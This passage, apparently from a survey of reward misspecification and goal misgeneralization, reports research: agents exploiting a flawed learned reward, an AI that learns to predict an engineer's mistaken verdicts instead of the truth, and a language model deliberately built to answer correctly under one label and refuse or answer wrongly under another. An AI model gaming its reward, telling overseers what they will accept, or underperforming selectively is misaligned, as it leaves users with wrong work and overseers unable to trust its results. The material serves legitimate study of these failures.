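The agents were good at maximizing the reward they had been given. In the feeding task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward, while the successful agent scored 124. By the true reward, the first agent scored -27 and the successful agent scored 129. Accuracy on new comparisons didn't reveal the problem because those comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data. Maximizing the learned reward then led the agent to behavior that appeared in neither the training data nor the new comparisons.

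Tien and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is present throughout training. Here, the reward model is already wrong, so an agent with a perfect causal model and no regret on its training reward can still do the wrong thing. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the mistake as causal confusion in reward learning, the counterpart of an imitator's reliance on a brake light.

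People's mistakes can enter the reward too. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI trained on an engineer's judgments of whether code is correct. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the policy with the highest reward is to predict the engineer's verdict rather than the truth. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would misjudge harder code later, predicting the verdict and predicting the truth earn the same reward during training, so training may produce either policy.

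One remedy is to remove misleading inputs. In the reaching task, the true reward depended on the arm's distance from the target and the effort of moving, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the joints. The agent learned to fold its arm and spin. It did better as Tien and colleagues removed more of these irrelevant inputs. They also recommend using more varied data and asking people for new comparisons during training. People could then reject attempts that end behind the head, much as an expert in DAgger corrects the learner in the situations it reaches.

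A newer method tries to separate the relevant features automatically. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies it to language models that learn from human feedback, using a reward model that splits its representation of an answer into a causal and a non-causal part. In tests on mathematical reasoning, the model's average reward hardly changed with answer length (a standard deviation of 0.03), while other reward models' averages varied much more and tended to be lower for long answers. This is good evidence that the method handles length, which researchers already knew to be misleading, but weaker evidence that it handles misleading features nobody has thought to check.

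### Training on the levels with the greatest regret

If the reward is reliable, a developer can look for situations where a proxy goal fails and train on those. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this approach. In the paper, a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal, and non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α during training to β afterward, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

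Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 percent of them. Scores range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average score may produce this mouse. If the cheese is later always somewhere else, the same mouse may lose almost everything. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than the shortfall ε that training tolerates, some acceptable policy will pursue the proxy perfectly after the shift and lose more than βC on the intended goal. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

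The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent has the most regret, and the agent tries to minimize that regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. By the theorem, any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score after the shift, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training mix. This assumes that the agent sees the whole level and that the adversary can choose any level that might occur later. The theorem about local interventions also uses a worst-case standard.

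Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well. If walls block off the cheese, every policy scores zero, so an adversary that sought low scores could keep choosing impossible mazes. Regret is also zero in these mazes, so an adversary that seeks high regret avoids them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, needed a fairly large share of distinguishing levels before the agents learned the intended goal:

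| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They compared this with two methods that train on high-regret levels. One saves the levels with the greatest estimated regret and returns to them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to saved levels. In the corner task, both methods worked when only 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, ACCEL with exact regret values, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

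Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible score on each level. A practical estimate uses the agent's best score so far instead. This estimate worked badly in the keys and chests environment, where the agent earns a reward only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent was unlikely to score highly on them by chance. The best score so far was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

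The methods also fail if distinguishing levels are too rare to find. When the original mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The approach also needs the reward to be correct on unusual levels, so it would not help the feeding robot, whose reward was wrong in the positions that mattered.

If no reward is available for the new situations, a person may have to choose between goals. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins but no rewards. Their proprietary algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end. A person can choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of new levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. An agent that maximized the average of both candidates,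 which requires no human choice, reached 65.42 percent. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice on levels with randomly placed coins, which the standard agent didn't have.

### Measurements on language models

Language models can misgeneralize a goal from a few examples. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten dialogues about evaluating expressions with exactly two unknown variables. Each dialogue included questions about the variables' values before the answer. When they then gave Gopher 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to produce at least one question first.

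In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) measured a more extreme case in a model they had deliberately built to fail. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and multiple-choice questions labeled A or B, with the same questions under both labels. They first trained the model to behave like a mixture of two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the opposite.

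They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labeled A. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model now nearly always answered as Alice. Training on questions labeled B had the opposite effect.

If the model follows character i with probability wᵢ, and that character earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training tasks, the model's average reward is Σ wᵢrᵢ. Training increases this sum by giving more weight to characters that earn higher rewards. The sum doesn't depend on how the characters behave on other tasks.

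A refusal doesn't by itself show that a model still has the skill. Barzdukas and colleagues also tested a version in which the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one, such as C when the answer is B. Training on one label again reduced accuracy on the other. A model can give that wrong answer consistently only if it can identify the right one, so this version is better evidence than a refusal that the skill survived.

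In another experiment, they labeled tasks with the years 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those, but it did poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance for that year but not for 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would see good results each time, but the model would still fail on the next year's tasks.

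The researchers built these failures in, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is broader, though it doesn't use language models. It trains agents in more than 100 ways and tests each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether an agent's behavior there can be predicted from how it was trained.
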